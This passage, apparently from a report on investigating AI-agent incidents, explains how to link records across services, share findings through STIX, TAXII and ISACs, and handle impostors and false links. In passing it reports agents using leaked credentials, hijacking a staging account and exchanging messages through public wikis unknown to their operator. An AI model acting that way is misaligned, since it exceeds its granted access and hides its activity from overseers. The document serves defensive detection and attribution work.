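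If a wiki accepts edits through ordinary page requests, an archiving program that follows every link could change or delete the evidence it is meant to save. Investigators should check what the links do before archiving the site. They should also keep any copy that contains credentials private, because public archives and scanning services may show it to everyone.

Each copy needs a capture time, preferably from an archive that the investigators do not control. The Arquivo.pt records of 17 June are valuable partly because they predate the Nightingale report by 11 weeks, so nobody could have made those requests to imitate it. However, a capture time gives only the latest possible date for the activity, because an index may record an address weeks after an agent wrote it. Zenity Labs' messages entered the backlink indexes between 10 May and 20 July. The May date shows that agents were active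 by then, a day before the first known attempt to edit a wiki, but the July date does not show that they were still active after the last edits on 2 July.

Investigators can also leave a few distinguishing details out of their published report, such as a recurring spelling mistake or unusual word order. If a trace found later contains one of them, its author probably did not work from the report. To show that they chose the details in advance, investigators can publish a hash of the list with the report and reveal the list later. They should add some random text to the list before hashing it, or someone might guess a short phrase and check it against the hash.

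This works less well when the original posts are still online, because a determined impostor can read them there. Wiedermann-Moeller also found new sites within hours because he had the full data, and a report that withheld too much might have left some of them undiscovered. Publishing most of the names and phrases, and withholding a handful for checking later finds, would have preserved much of that benefit. Researchers could then verify a new site by asking the original authors to compare it with the withheld details, without learning what those details are.

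## Deciding whether two records belong together

Some records found in logs or on the open web resemble one another only by chance. Statisticians have long had the same problem with people who appear in several official files without a common identity number. In 1959 Newcombe and colleagues used a computer to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia with 114,471 marriage records by comparing names, initials and birthplaces, none of which was entirely reliable. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*, a review by Binette and Steorts (2020), reports that the program found about 98.3% of the true matches and that about 0.7% of its links were wrong. The same method applies to agents' records, but investigators should expect more errors because agents, unlike most married couples, may have reason to disguise themselves.

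### What one matching feature is worth

The standard method dates from 1969, when Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, gave Newcombe's approach a mathematical basis. For each feature that two records might share, it needs two probabilities:

- m, the chance that the feature agrees if the records come from the same source
- u, the chance that it agrees if they come from different sources

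The source can be a run, an agent group or an operator. The investigator has to choose one before estimating m and u, because both depend on the choice. For example, two sessions from one run will often share an address, but two runs started by the same operator may not.

If the feature agrees, the odds of a link rise by a factor of m/u, the likelihood ratio. If it disagrees, the factor is (1 − m)/(1 − u). Suppose a run uses the same stolen credential at two services 60% of the time, and an unrelated visitor almost never has it. Finding the credential at both services is very strong evidence of a link, but finding it at only one merely cuts the odds to 40% of what they were. If one of the services does not log credentials, the factor is 1 and the odds stay the same, though this gap in the log is easy to mistake for a disagreement.

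Matches on rare values should carry more weight than matches on common ones. Fellegi and Sunter gave more weight to a shared unusual surname than to a shared common one, and a match on a small hosting company's network should likewise count for more than a match on Microsoft's.

Fellegi and Sunter's method adds up the logarithms of the ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and compares the total with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links, pairs below the lower one are non-links, and a person examines the "possible links" in between. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for fixed rates of the two kinds of error, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for a person to examine. The proof does not depend on how common true matches are. But an investigator also wants to know how likely a particular link is to be right, and that depends heavily on the number of other candidates.

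### A worked example

Bayes' rule takes the number of candidates into account. The prior odds are the odds of a link before anyone compares the features, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards:

posterior odds = prior odds × (m/u for the first feature) × (m/u for the second) × ...

Odds of x to 1 correspond to a probability of x/(x + 1).

In an illustrative example, service A has one suspicious session and service B had 50,000 sessions that day. The investigator assumes that exactly one of B's sessions came from the same run as the session at A, so the prior odds for any one of them are about 1 to 50,000. One session at B used the same credential as the session at A, took place within half an hour of it, and came from the same cloud provider's address range.

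| Evidence | m | u | m/u | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1 to 50,000 | 0.002% |
| Same cloud range | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 1 to 5,263 | 0.02% |
| Similar timing | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 1 to 132 | 0.75% |
| Same credential, if secret | 0.6 | 0.000001 | 600,000 | 4,560 to 1 | 99.98% |
| Same credential, if publicly exposed | 0.6 | 0.001 | 600 | 4.56 to 1 | 82% |

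The last two rows are alternatives. A match on both cloud range and timing multiplies the odds by 380. However, about 100 unrelated sessions at B would also match on both (50,000 × 0.10 × 0.02), so any one matching session is very unlikely to be the right one.

The same credential in two records proves that they belong together only if the credential was secret. If it was publicly exposed, as many of the credentials agents used in July 2026 were, almost one in five links based on it would be wrong.

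The prior also matters. If there was only a one in ten chance that the run visited service B, the prior odds fall to 1 to 500,000. The probability that the records belong together is still 99.8% with the secret credential, but only 31% with the exposed one.

### Estimating m and u

Investigators can estimate u for common features by counting. *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) gives u as the number of non-matching pairs that agree on the feature, divided by the number of all non-matching pairs. If 5,000 of B's 50,000 sessions came from the cloud range, u is about 0.10. Nearly all the sessions are unrelated to the incident, so the investigator can count them all without knowing which one is the match. The traffic should come from the same day if possible. Figures from a quiet week will be too low if a popular benchmark has since sent hundreds of other agents to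 the site.

A sample of 50,000 sessions is too small to measure a rate of one in a million. If none of the unrelated sessions used the credential, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 50,000, at 95% confidence. Setting u to that rate lowers the probability in the example from 99.98% to 98.7%. Justifying a smaller u requires knowing how the owner created the secret and who could read it. For a long random key, u is in practice the chance that somebody else obtained a copy.

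A matching secret deserves more suspicion if a model invented it. The security firm Irregular tested GPT, Claude and Gemini and found that all three generated weak, predictable passwords. Irregular's *Vibe Password Generation* reports that coding agents are prone to using such passwords without the developer's knowledge. When the researchers collected 50 passwords from Claude, only 30 were distinct and one appeared 18 times, according to ITPro's *Using AI to generate passwords is a terrible idea, experts warn*.

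Suppose the "secret" two sessions share is that repeated password, and an unrelated run of the same model had to invent a password at B. On those figures, u would be about 0.36, and the match would less than double the odds. GitGuardian, another security company, has since studied whether a leaked password can reveal which model generated it. Such a method could at most link the two sessions to the same model.

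Estimating m is harder because it requires pairs known to belong together, and an incident may yield only a few. Investigators can create more by running the suspected agent on both sites themselves. But an error in m usually does less damage. Changing m from 0.3 to 0.9 triples the odds, whereas a wrong guess about whether a credential was public can change them a thousandfold.

### Counting the same evidence twice

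Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the features are independent, both when the two records come from the same source and when they come from different ones. Fellegi and Sunter assumed, for instance, that a chance agreement on name was unrelated to a chance agreement on address. Many details in a web request are not independent, because the same browser produces them.

Suppose that, leaving the credential aside, the two sessions also share a TLS fingerprint, a User-Agent string and a header order, and that each of these is shared by a tenth of B's visitors. Treating the three as independent multiplies the odds by roughly 1,000 and raises the probability from 0.75% to 88%. But if the same tenth of visitors has all three, because they use the same version of Chrome, the three together multiply the odds by only 10, and the correct probability is 7%. Investigators can avoid this error by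 treating related details as one feature and counting how many visitors have the whole combination.

Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method would tolerate some dependence if the files contained enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts describe a 2019 study that supports this. In that study, a model that allowed for dependence improved accuracy when the features were poor at telling records apart, but made little difference when they were good. Double counting is therefore most dangerous when an investigator combines many weak matches to build a case.

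### False links at scale

A rule that rarely links unrelated records can still produce many false links if it is applied to enough pairs. If a rule wrongly links one unrelated pair in a million, comparing one suspicious session with 50,000 others will produce an average of 0.05 false links. Comparing every session at A with every session at B, with 50,000 at each, means 2.5 billion comparisons and about 2,500 false links. Even if there were 100 real links and the rule found them all, about 96% of its results would be wrong. Comparing all sessions between every two of ten services that size would produce about 112,500 false links.

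Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit an intrusion detector. False links limit record linking in the same way, so investigators should start from sessions they already have reason to suspect.

Investigators can also compare only sessions that agree on something basic, such as the hour. Record linkage specialists call this "blocking", a term unrelated to blocking an agent. It saves a great deal of computing, but every remaining pair already agrees on the hour, so investigators can't count that agreement again as evidence of a match.

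False links do more harm when a program joins records into groups. If session A matches B, and B matches C, the program will usually put all three together, so one false link can merge two large, unrelated groups. If each link has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, a chain of five links has only a 59% chance of being right throughout.

*Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) reports this problem in predicting which Bitcoin addresses belonged to the same owner. Joining all the predicted links caused "cluster collapse", in which unrelated owners ended up in the same group, even with a high threshold for each link. Owners who often dealt with one another were particularly hard to keep apart, because every transaction was another chance for a false link. The researchers prevented large-scale collapse by restricting which groups the program could merge.

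A busy relay or a widely copied credential could cause the same kind of collapse among agents' records. Investigators could require two independent links before merging groups, and compare records A and C directly whenever both logs are available. They should also check that every link in the chain represents the same relationship. If A and B came from one run, but B and C merely used the same model, the chain is almost no evidence of who was behind C.

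### Other explanations and planted evidence

"Different sources" covers several possibilities, and some of them make a match much more likely than ordinary traffic would suggest. An investigator should consider at least these:

| Other explanation | What it would make match | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents had the same task | Search queries, targets, names based on the task | Look for details that arose during the run, such as a random file name or a mistake |
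| Both used the same tool | TLS fingerprint, typing rhythm, error handling | Run the tool on an unrelated task and see whether the match persists |
| Both found the same public leak | Credentials, file paths, copied code | Find out when the leak appeared and who else used it |
| Somebody imitated the agent | Names, wording, anything already published | Look for a match on details that the imitator could not have known |

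These explanations can also apply together. Two agents taking the same benchmark in the same harness might choose similar file names, make requests at a similar pace and find the same exposed key without any contact. The investigator would then need the value of u for agents on that benchmark, which could be far higher than the value for all visitors.

Labels can mislead too, and in the July 2026 attack a difference in the software was better evidence than its label. On 30 July Hugging Face corrected its attribution of the outside software involved. According to Dubach, an unknown third party had deployed a harness and labelled it CyberGym, the name of a security benchmark, but the harness had an endpoint (an address that accepts requests) that the original CyberGym software does not provide.

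Deliberate deception is hard to fit into the calculation because an impostor wants the features to match. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of B's 50,000 sessions belongs to an impostor who has copied all three features in the worked example, including the secret credential. The impostor's session would certainly match, while the genuine one has a 46% chance of matching on all three (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.6). The probability that a matching session is genuine falls from 99.98% to about 98%. Finding a fourth feature that the impostor had also copied would not raise that probability.

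The chance of an impostor therefore limits how certain anyone can be, however rare the features are. That chance is small for a secret that few people could have read, but much larger for the wiki agents' published names and phrases. *An Argumentation-Based Framework to Address the Attribution Problem in Cyber-Warfare* (2014) stresses how easily an adversary can plant false evidence, and proposes software to help analysts reason about conflicting evidence. An investigator can test a single link in a similar way by removing each feature in turn and recalculating. If the conclusion depends only on one feature that is easy to forge, it is not very reliable.

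### Measured error rates

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for linking AI agents across independent services. The closest measurements are for linking people's accounts. These are usually precision, the share of proposed links that are right, and recall, the share of real links that the method finds.

*On the Reliability of Profile Matching Across Large Online Social Networks* (Goga, Loiseau and colleagues, 2015) tests methods for matching Twitter profiles to Facebook profiles by name, location, photo and friends. On a small random sample, the best classifiers achieved more than 90% recall at 95% precision. Recall fell to 19% when the researchers added Facebook profiles with similar names to reproduce the difficulty of searching the whole site. Assuming that each person had at most one matching profile raised recall to 29%, and human workers reached 40% under similar conditions.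 For 60% of the Twitter profiles, a different person on Facebook had exactly the same name. A company that tests its linking rule on only a few hundred sessions could overestimate the rule's reliability just as badly.

Language models have considerably improved account matching. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts in a pool of about 89,000 from the forum Hacker News. They removed names and links from the forum accounts, had models summarise each person's posts, and used further models to choose and check the most likely candidate. Recall was 45.1% at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an older method. These people had publicly linked their own accounts, so they may have been easier to match than people who wanted to stay anonymous.

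Matching worked much better when there was more shared material. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users only by the films they discussed, recall at 90% precision rose from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. An agent that makes a single forum post leaves even less to compare.

Every LinkedIn profile in the test had a match somewhere in the pool, which an investigator cannot assume. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the precision when only a fraction π of the queries have one:

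precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Among queries that have a match, R is the share the method links correctly (its recall) and W is the share it links to the wrong candidate. F is the share of queries without a match that it links anyway. For example, if R = 45%, W = 0.45% and F = 0.5%, precision is 99% when every query has a match but 47% when only one in a hundred does.

A stricter threshold can restore precision, but the method then finds fewer links. In another test on Reddit accounts, Lermen and colleagues still achieved at least 9% recall at 90% precision when only one query in 10,000 had a match.

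Studies of coordinated political accounts are closer to the problem of finding agent groups, but they show less about accuracy. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) identified 40 coordinated accounts in an operation that spanned X, YouTube and other websites, using a threshold set to limit false positives. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) searched Telegram, Facebook and X using a method that needs no confirmed examples, but without them it cannot measure how often it is wrong. The researchers also warn that similarity scores are distributed differently on different platforms, so combining them may favour some platforms. A score that is rare on a code host may be common on a forum, so investigators should estimate u separately for each service.

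Identifying the actor is even harder. *CLOUDBURST* (2026) tested whether decoys planted in cloud services could help identify an attacker from among ten candidates. The highest posterior probability its system reached was about 0.52, from a decoy cloud credential, which was well below the study's 0.85 threshold for high confidence.

### How sure to be before acting

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. Binette and Steorts trace this approach to Tepping, who proposed in 1968 that the investigator should choose whichever action has the lowest expected cost. If acting on a false link does harm H, and failing to act on a true one does harm D, acting is better when the probability of a link is above H/(H + D). The ratios here are illustrative:

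| Action | H to D | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Privately warn another service | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Suspend one session | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Block an account | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Publicly name an operator | 99 to 1 | 99% |

On these figures, the 82% link through an exposed credential justifies a private warning and a temporary suspension, but not a permanent block. The 0.75% link justifies none of the four, although B should keep the record in case more evidence appears. The harms also change during an incident. If an agent is deleting customers' files, D is much larger, so it makes sense to block the account on weaker evidence.

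A public accusation depends on who operated the sessions as well as whether they are linked. If there is an 82% chance that the sessions at A and B belong together, and a 90% chance that a particular company operated the session at A, the link supports only about a 74% chance that the company also operated the session at B. It is often better to treat the pair as a possible link, in Fellegi and Sunter's terms, and ask for another record before naming anyone.

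Many security companies express confidence in words. Sophos, for example, uses "high confidence" for judgements that draw on good reporting from several sources, consider alternatives and have little potential for deception, and it warns that even these may be wrong. Such descriptions are useful, but another company cannot recalculate them. If the investigator also states the prior and the value of u for each feature, the recipient can correct those numbers, as a credential's owner might if they know it had been public for a month.

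## Sending the finding to other services

An investigator who has linked two records will usually want other services to search their own logs for the same agent. If the investigator sends the finding by email, each recipient has to copy addresses and times by hand, and one mistyped character can cause a missed match. Many security teams therefore use STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard machine-readable format for describing threats and indicators.

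### What goes in a STIX message

A STIX message is a set of objects that refer to one another. OASIS (2021), the standards body that maintains the format, approved version 2.1 in June 2021. The corrected text, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025), defines about 40 types of object, but a report about an agent mostly needs seven:

| Object | What it contains | Use in an agent incident |
|---|---|---|
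| Observed data | What a service recorded, when, and how many times | The log entries themselves |
| Indicator | A pattern that software can search for, with dates | The web address of a staging account |
| Sighting | A claim that somebody saw an indicator or other object | Another service's reply |
| Infrastructure | Machines, accounts or software used for some purpose | A staging account or a relay |
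| Intrusion set | Activity that analysts believe one organisation directs, even if they can't name it | An agent group |
| Identity | A person, organisation or system | The service making the report |
| Relationship | A named connection between two objects | The link between records and a group |

The format separates observed data, which is raw information with no claim about its meaning, from sightings, which are judgements. A recipient who doubts a sighting can still use the log entries it is based on.

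Most of these objects can have a confidence value from 0 to 100, which shows how sure the sender is that the object is correct. If the sender leaves it out, the confidence is unspecified, and recipients should not read that as certainty. An investigator who thinks a link is 82% likely should put 82 on the relationship rather than on the records it connects, because those records may be beyond doubt. The prior and the value of u for each feature have no fields of their own, but they can go in the description. Another company can then attach an opinion to the relationship, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without disputing the records.

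An indicator must have a start date but not an end date. Without an end date, it remains valid indefinitely.

### A staging account seen by two services

Suppose the agent in the invented case also saved files to a storage account called kestrel41. The cloud service finds the account's web address in the job that the agent ran, and sends an indicator to the code host. The code host searches its own records, finds the address in three uploaded files, and replies with a sighting. In shortened form, with simplified identifiers, the two objects look like this:

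```
{
  "type": "indicator",
  "id": "indicator--1",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--cloud-service",
  "pattern": "[url:value LIKE 'https://store.example/kestrel41/%']",
  "pattern_type": "stix",
  "valid_from": "2026-10-05T14:03:20Z",
  "valid_until": "2026-11-04T14:03:20Z",
  "confidence": 90
}
{
  "type": "sighting",
  "id": "sighting--1",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--code-host",
  "sighting_of_ref": "indicator--1",
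  "where_sighted_refs": ["identity--code-host"],
  "observed_data_refs": ["observed-data--1"],
  "first_seen": "2026-10-05T14:09:15Z",
  "last_seen": "2026-10-05T14:41:52Z",
  "count": 3
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| pattern | Search for any web address under the kestrel41 account; the % sign stands for whatever follows |
| valid_until | Stop treating the address as suspicious after 30 days unless somebody renews the indicator |
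| sighting_of_ref | The code host is replying to the cloud service's indicator |
| where_sighted_refs | The code host saw it on its own systems and is not passing on someone else's report |
| observed_data_refs | The log entries behind the claim |
| count | It saw the indicator three times |

A count of zero means that a service looked and found nothing, so a paste site that deletes its logs after a day should not report zero for activity that happened a week earlier.

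The sighting establishes only that both services saw the same account. To claim that one agent group was behind both records, the cloud service would add an intrusion set for the group and connect it to the account, described as infrastructure of the type "staging". The relationship between an intrusion set and infrastructure can be "use", "compromise" or "own". "Own" would have been wrong in July 2026, because the agents' staging account belonged to someone whose credential had leaked. The description should specify whether the link is to a run, a group, a type of agent or an operator, since STIX has no field for that distinction.

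### Identifying the actor as an AI agent

STIX has no standard value for an AI agent. Its list of threat actor types has 13 entries, including "criminal", "spy" and "insider-accidental", and all except "unknown" describe people or organisations. Its list of identity classes includes "system", but the example OASIS gives is security monitoring software. Both lists are open, so a sender can write "ai-agent", though other companies' software probably won't recognise it. The model and the harness could each go in an object that describes software, but there is no obvious place for a run.

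No published extension appears to fill this gap. The nearest proposal, by Kim and Kim, adds details to STIX about the AI model that detected an attack, not the one that carried it out.

Adding the missing fields would not be difficult. The sender writes a schema, which is a file that lists the new fields and the values they allow, and creates an extension definition object that gives its location and version. It can then attach the fields to an existing object:

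```
"extensions": {
  "extension-definition--1": {
    "extension_type": "property-extension",
    "actor_kind": "ai-agent",
    "model": "unknown",
    "harness": "OpenClaw",
    "run_id": "r-58213",
    "basis": "inferred-from-behaviour"
  }
}
```

The field names here are invented. "Basis" may be the most important, because it separates a developer's confirmation from a guess or from a name the agent gave itself, as happened on the German wiki. The run belongs on the observed data rather than the intrusion set, because a group contains many runs. The model may belong there too, because the July group contained two models.

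OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025) lets anyone write an extension and gives short-term needs and sharing within a trusted group as reasons to keep one private. Companies dealing with an incident could therefore agree on these fields quickly. A public version would be better, since otherwise each group will invent its own names for the same things. The policy describes a shared repository for extensions, but the arrangements still seem unsettled. In April 2026, a committee member was planning to discuss the idea of maintaining one (Mates and Studer, *Implementation observation concerning STIX trust-score modelling*, 2026).

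A recipient's software may ignore an extension it does not support, or reject the content altogether. The sender should therefore repeat the main facts in the plain-text description, where a person can read them.

### TAXII and the Traffic Light Protocol

TAXII is the companion standard for moving STIX objects between organisations. A service sends its objects over an encrypted web connection to a TAXII server, which stores them in collections. Other members' software checks the server at intervals for new objects. If it checks hourly, a new indicator arrives half an hour late on average.

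TAXII controls who can read a collection, but not what they do with the contents afterwards. For that, senders use the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels maintained by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams:

| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who receive it | Plans for shutting out an agent that is still active |
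| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation | Details that would identify a victim |
| TLP:AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | The staging account's address |
| TLP:GREEN | The wider security community, but not the public | An agent's typical sequence of actions |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public summary |

These labels work by agreement, and nothing technical stops a recipient from forwarding a message. A label that is too strict can also keep recipients from acting on the finding. For example, an analyst who receives an address under TLP:RED is not allowed to pass it to the colleague who runs the log search.

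STIX allows different labels for different parts of one object, so a company could mark an indicator's name green and its pattern amber. But the labels built into version 2.1 come from an older edition of TLP, with "white" in place of CLEAR and no AMBER+STRICT. The newer labels need an extension. Software that ignores unfamiliar extensions could lose the restriction, so companies should test for this before sending anything sensitive.

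### How a report passes through an ISAC

A company that doesn't know who else the agent visited can send its report to an ISAC, which passes it to all its members. ISACs differ in their procedures, but a report typically goes through these steps:

1. The company decides whether to report. Its lawyers may want to approve the text, and they have some reason for caution. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* notes, for example, that a new US government council for infrastructure operators lacks its predecessor's liability protections.
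2. The ISAC receives the report through a web portal, by email, in a chat channel or over TAXII.
3. Its analysts check the report. They look for personal data, ask about unclear entries, and remove addresses that many innocent people use.
4. They take out the company's name if it wishes to remain anonymous. STIX supports this, because a sender may leave the creator's identity blank.
5. The ISAC sends the result to members, who decide whether to search their logs, block something or do nothing.

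Software can complete steps 2 and 5 in seconds. Approval, checking and waiting for someone at the receiving company to read the report take hours. If approval takes six hours and the report waits another six in the analysts' queue, agents working at July's average of about 160 recovered actions an hour would take roughly 1,900 more actions before any member heard of them.

A service could reduce the delay by sending the report in two parts. The first would contain only a few indicators, with a modest confidence value and an expiry date a day or two away. Lawyers can approve this format in advance, which they can't do for an explanation of the finding. The explanation could follow once the lawyers and analysts had finished with it.

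Anonymising a report can also remove the most important evidence. Deleting internal hostnames is sensible when they belong to the victim, but an analyst who did so routinely would have deleted the one that pointed to OpenAI in July. Before deleting a hostname, the analyst should ask the reporting company whether it recognises the name. If it doesn't, the name may belong to the agent's operator, and the ISAC should contact the operator privately before sending the name to everyone.

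### Direct calls, the Frontier Model Forum and account-level exchanges

An ISAC is a good way to reach many companies that might hold a matching record. Other channels suit other purposes:

| Channel | Who takes part | What it is good for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sector ISAC | Companies in one sector | Finding other services that saw the agent | Slow checks; few members outside the sector |
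| Direct call | Two security teams | Comparing sensitive evidence quickly | The caller must know whom to ask |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large AI developers | Comparing faults that several models may share | Does not include most of the services where agents act |
| OpenID Shared Signals | Companies with users in common | Ending sessions and warning about accounts within seconds | Both sides must recognise the same account |
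| Lantern | Technology companies | Passing on account details as leads | Covers only child sexual exploitation and abuse |

Direct contact worked for OpenAI and Hugging Face in July, but it doesn't warn a third company that neither thinks to contact. For instance, a wider warning about the staging account at another company would have been worthwhile, since other services might have received files from it.

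The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. If agents from one developer begin using public wikis to exchange messages, the others have good reason to check their own models for the same behavior. The Forum is less useful for correlating logs, because the operators of most wikis and code hosts are not members.

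Shared Signals is a protocol from the OpenID Foundation, a standards group for online identity. Companies use it to tell each other that a session has ended, a credential may have leaked or an account is disabled. If mlowe_dev had joined the forum by signing in with an account from a large email provider, the provider could warn the forum as soon as it suspended that account. The protocol does not help when the agent has made separate accounts with nothing in common, as many agents do. Companies exchange these messages directly, so there is no central count of them.

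Lantern is the closest existing model for sharing information about suspicious accounts between rival platforms. The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against child sexual exploitation, launched it in 2023. Participants share signals such as email addresses, usernames and web addresses, and each company investigates under its own rules before acting. The Tech Coalition reports that participants added nearly 300,000 signals in 2024 and took action against about 100,000 accounts. A similar programme for agents could handle a large volume, but mistakes would be a harder problem because an agent's account may belong to a customer who has done nothing wrong, whereas companies broadly agree on what child abuse material is.

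### The proposed AI-ISAC

The United States has considered setting up an ISAC for AI since July 2025, but there is no sign that one had opened by early December 2026. The government has meanwhile started several other groups:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a playbook for sharing information about AI security voluntarily |
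| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan calls for an AI-ISAC |
| February 2026 | A CISA official says that a draft memo is under discussion and there is no timeline |
| June 2026 | An executive order calls for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities |
| July 2026 | The White House announces a coordination group of AI developers and essential services |
| October 2026 | President Trump announces an AI task force |
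| November 2026 | The task force discusses how to encourage reports of AI-powered attacks |

CISA (2025) describes its playbook as a set of voluntary processes. The AI Action Plan would have added a permanent body, an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan made the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI centre and the White House's cyber office responsible for it. It would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

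On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, gave reporters the most recent detailed account of progress on the AI information-sharing center. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* reports that the memo was "pre-decisional", with a couple of options still open. Andersen wanted to avoid duplicating private groups' existing work and to make the center good enough that the industry would not feel the need to create a parallel one.

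The later groups have a different purpose. The June order's clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scans for software flaws, confirm them and help distribute patches, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The coordination group carries out the same order. Rozen reported on it for Reuters on 14 July, the day after Hugging Face shut out the agents. Its members share flaws that they find using AI. They include developers of openly available models, though Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) notes that the White House's cyber director did not name any. This remit would cover a flaw that agents exploited, but apparently not a hijacked staging account or a list of the agents' usernames.

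The October task force comes closer. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports the president's announcement that it would coordinate the government's work with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society. It has a subcommittee on incident reporting and response. On 12 November, members discussed how operators in banking, energy and emergency services could report attacks without worrying about legal consequences, but they adopted no rule, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). CISA, which has the established contacts with such operators, has been absent from public discussion of the task force. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who think the group could stumble without CISA. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes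 an August report that had instead recommended making AI an official critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as its lead agency.

### Existing bodies or a new one

Some people who already do this work think a new centre is unnecessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, by IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, argues that AI is one of many tools an attacker may use, and that nobody has set up an ISAC for phishing or customised malware. IT-ISAC already has forums on AI threats, and other ISACs also watch for these threats and exchange information through a national council. They also know how an attack on a hospital differs from one on a bank. IT-ISAC adds that nothing now prevents the government from sharing any information it has about AI threats.

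These arguments are good when a human attacker uses AI against companies in one sector, but less convincing for agents like those of July and the wiki incident. In both cases the operator was an AI developer that did not know what its agents were doing, and only the developer had the records that could settle the question. No single sector ISAC would cover all the affected sites, which included an AI platform, a university, government agencies and a teacher's chemistry wiki. A body that included the main developers could at least ask all of them on the same day whether a set of indicators matched their runs.

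Developers could arrange that without a new organisation by joining existing ISACs and naming a team to answer such questions. OpenAI already works with the ISAC for state and local governments in a pilot that Center for Internet Security (2026) announced in September, although the pilot is about how AI can help defenders, not how to trace agents. Using existing ISACs would probably be faster than setting up the AI-ISAC, which has been under discussion for more than 16 months. It would also mean fewer copies of each report in circulation. IT-ISAC, however, has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre could compete with it for members and attention.

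Companies can also set up an ISAC themselves. In May 2026 eight US communications companies, including AT&T, Comcast and Verizon, launched the C2 ISAC, a nonprofit whose first board consists of their chief information security officers. McCann (2026), in *US Comms Giants Unite for New Cyber Initiative*, connects the launch with concern about AI-driven attacks. The group builds on a centre that dates from 1984 and was for cooperation with the government. The group's members own networks, so they could help identify which customer used an IP address at a given moment. They would contribute less when an agent runs in a cloud company's data centre and connects to other cloud services.

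### Services with no channel

In the invented case, the cloud service might belong to an ISAC, and the code host might have a security team that other companies know. The paste site could easily be one person's hobby. Its owner would then have no ISAC membership or TAXII server, and might not know that a 48 KB paste mattered to anyone.

DSEWiki's moderator noticed the agents about 12 weeks before outside researchers did, but had no obvious place to send some of the best evidence of the incident. To join an ISAC, an organization normally has to belong to the right sector, and often has to pay fees and sign a confidentiality agreement. The new US groups concentrate on critical infrastructure, which leaves out small wikis.

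Small sites need a way to report that requires no special software. A web form that asked for the page, the time and a copy of the text would be enough, and the body that ran it could convert the answers into STIX. Hosting companies could also take reports, since they already receive abuse complaints and can see whether several customers have the same problem. Until something like this exists, volunteer groups such as the Nightingale Collective will probably continue to do this work.

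A small host will not be able to use a STIX file, but most administrators can search a log for three strings sent in a plain email. The sender should explain where the strings came from and ask the recipient to copy any matching records before deleting anything.

### Old, repeated and missing reports

Security teams often act on shared indicators automatically, so errors in a report can spread quickly. Old addresses are a common cause of errors, since a service that blocks a sandbox's address a week later will block whoever has it by then. An expiry date helps if the sender includes one and the recipient's software applies it. The sender can also revoke an indicator it no longer believes, but OASIS does not specify what recipients should do with revoked data, so the address may stay on a block list. A service can still use an expired indicator to search its old logs from the hours when the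 agent had the address.

Some addresses, such as the July relay's, should never go on a block list because innocent people use them. A company that wants others to look for such an address could send it as observed data, which contains no claim that the address is harmful, and write "search, do not block" in the description. STIX has an object for recommended actions, but it currently holds only text because the field for instructions that software could carry out is still a placeholder.

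Repeated reports can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose the cloud service reports kestrel41 to an ISAC, which removes the service's name, and a security company then includes the ISAC's version in its own feed. A recipient could mistake one observation for three. If that observation multiplies the odds of a link by 20, and the odds were 1 to 1,000 beforehand, they correctly become 1 to 50, or about 2%. Treating the three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 8,000 instead, which gives 8 to 1, or 89%.

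Anonymising a report makes this error more likely. Under OASIS's rules, anyone who republishes an object with omissions must give it a new identifier, so the ISAC's copy no longer matches the original. The ISAC can add a "derived-from" relationship that points to the original, but a member who also has the original would then learn who sent it. There is also a "duplicate-of" relationship, and a sighting can be marked as a summary of earlier ones. When none of these is present, recipients should compare the times of the first and last observations. If both match to the second, the two reports probably come from the same log.

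The new identifier also complicates corrections, because only the creator of an object may revise or revoke it. If the cloud service finds that kestrel41 was harmless and revokes its indicator, the ISAC's version stays valid until the ISAC revokes it too. An ISAC should therefore keep a private list matching each of its reports to the original.

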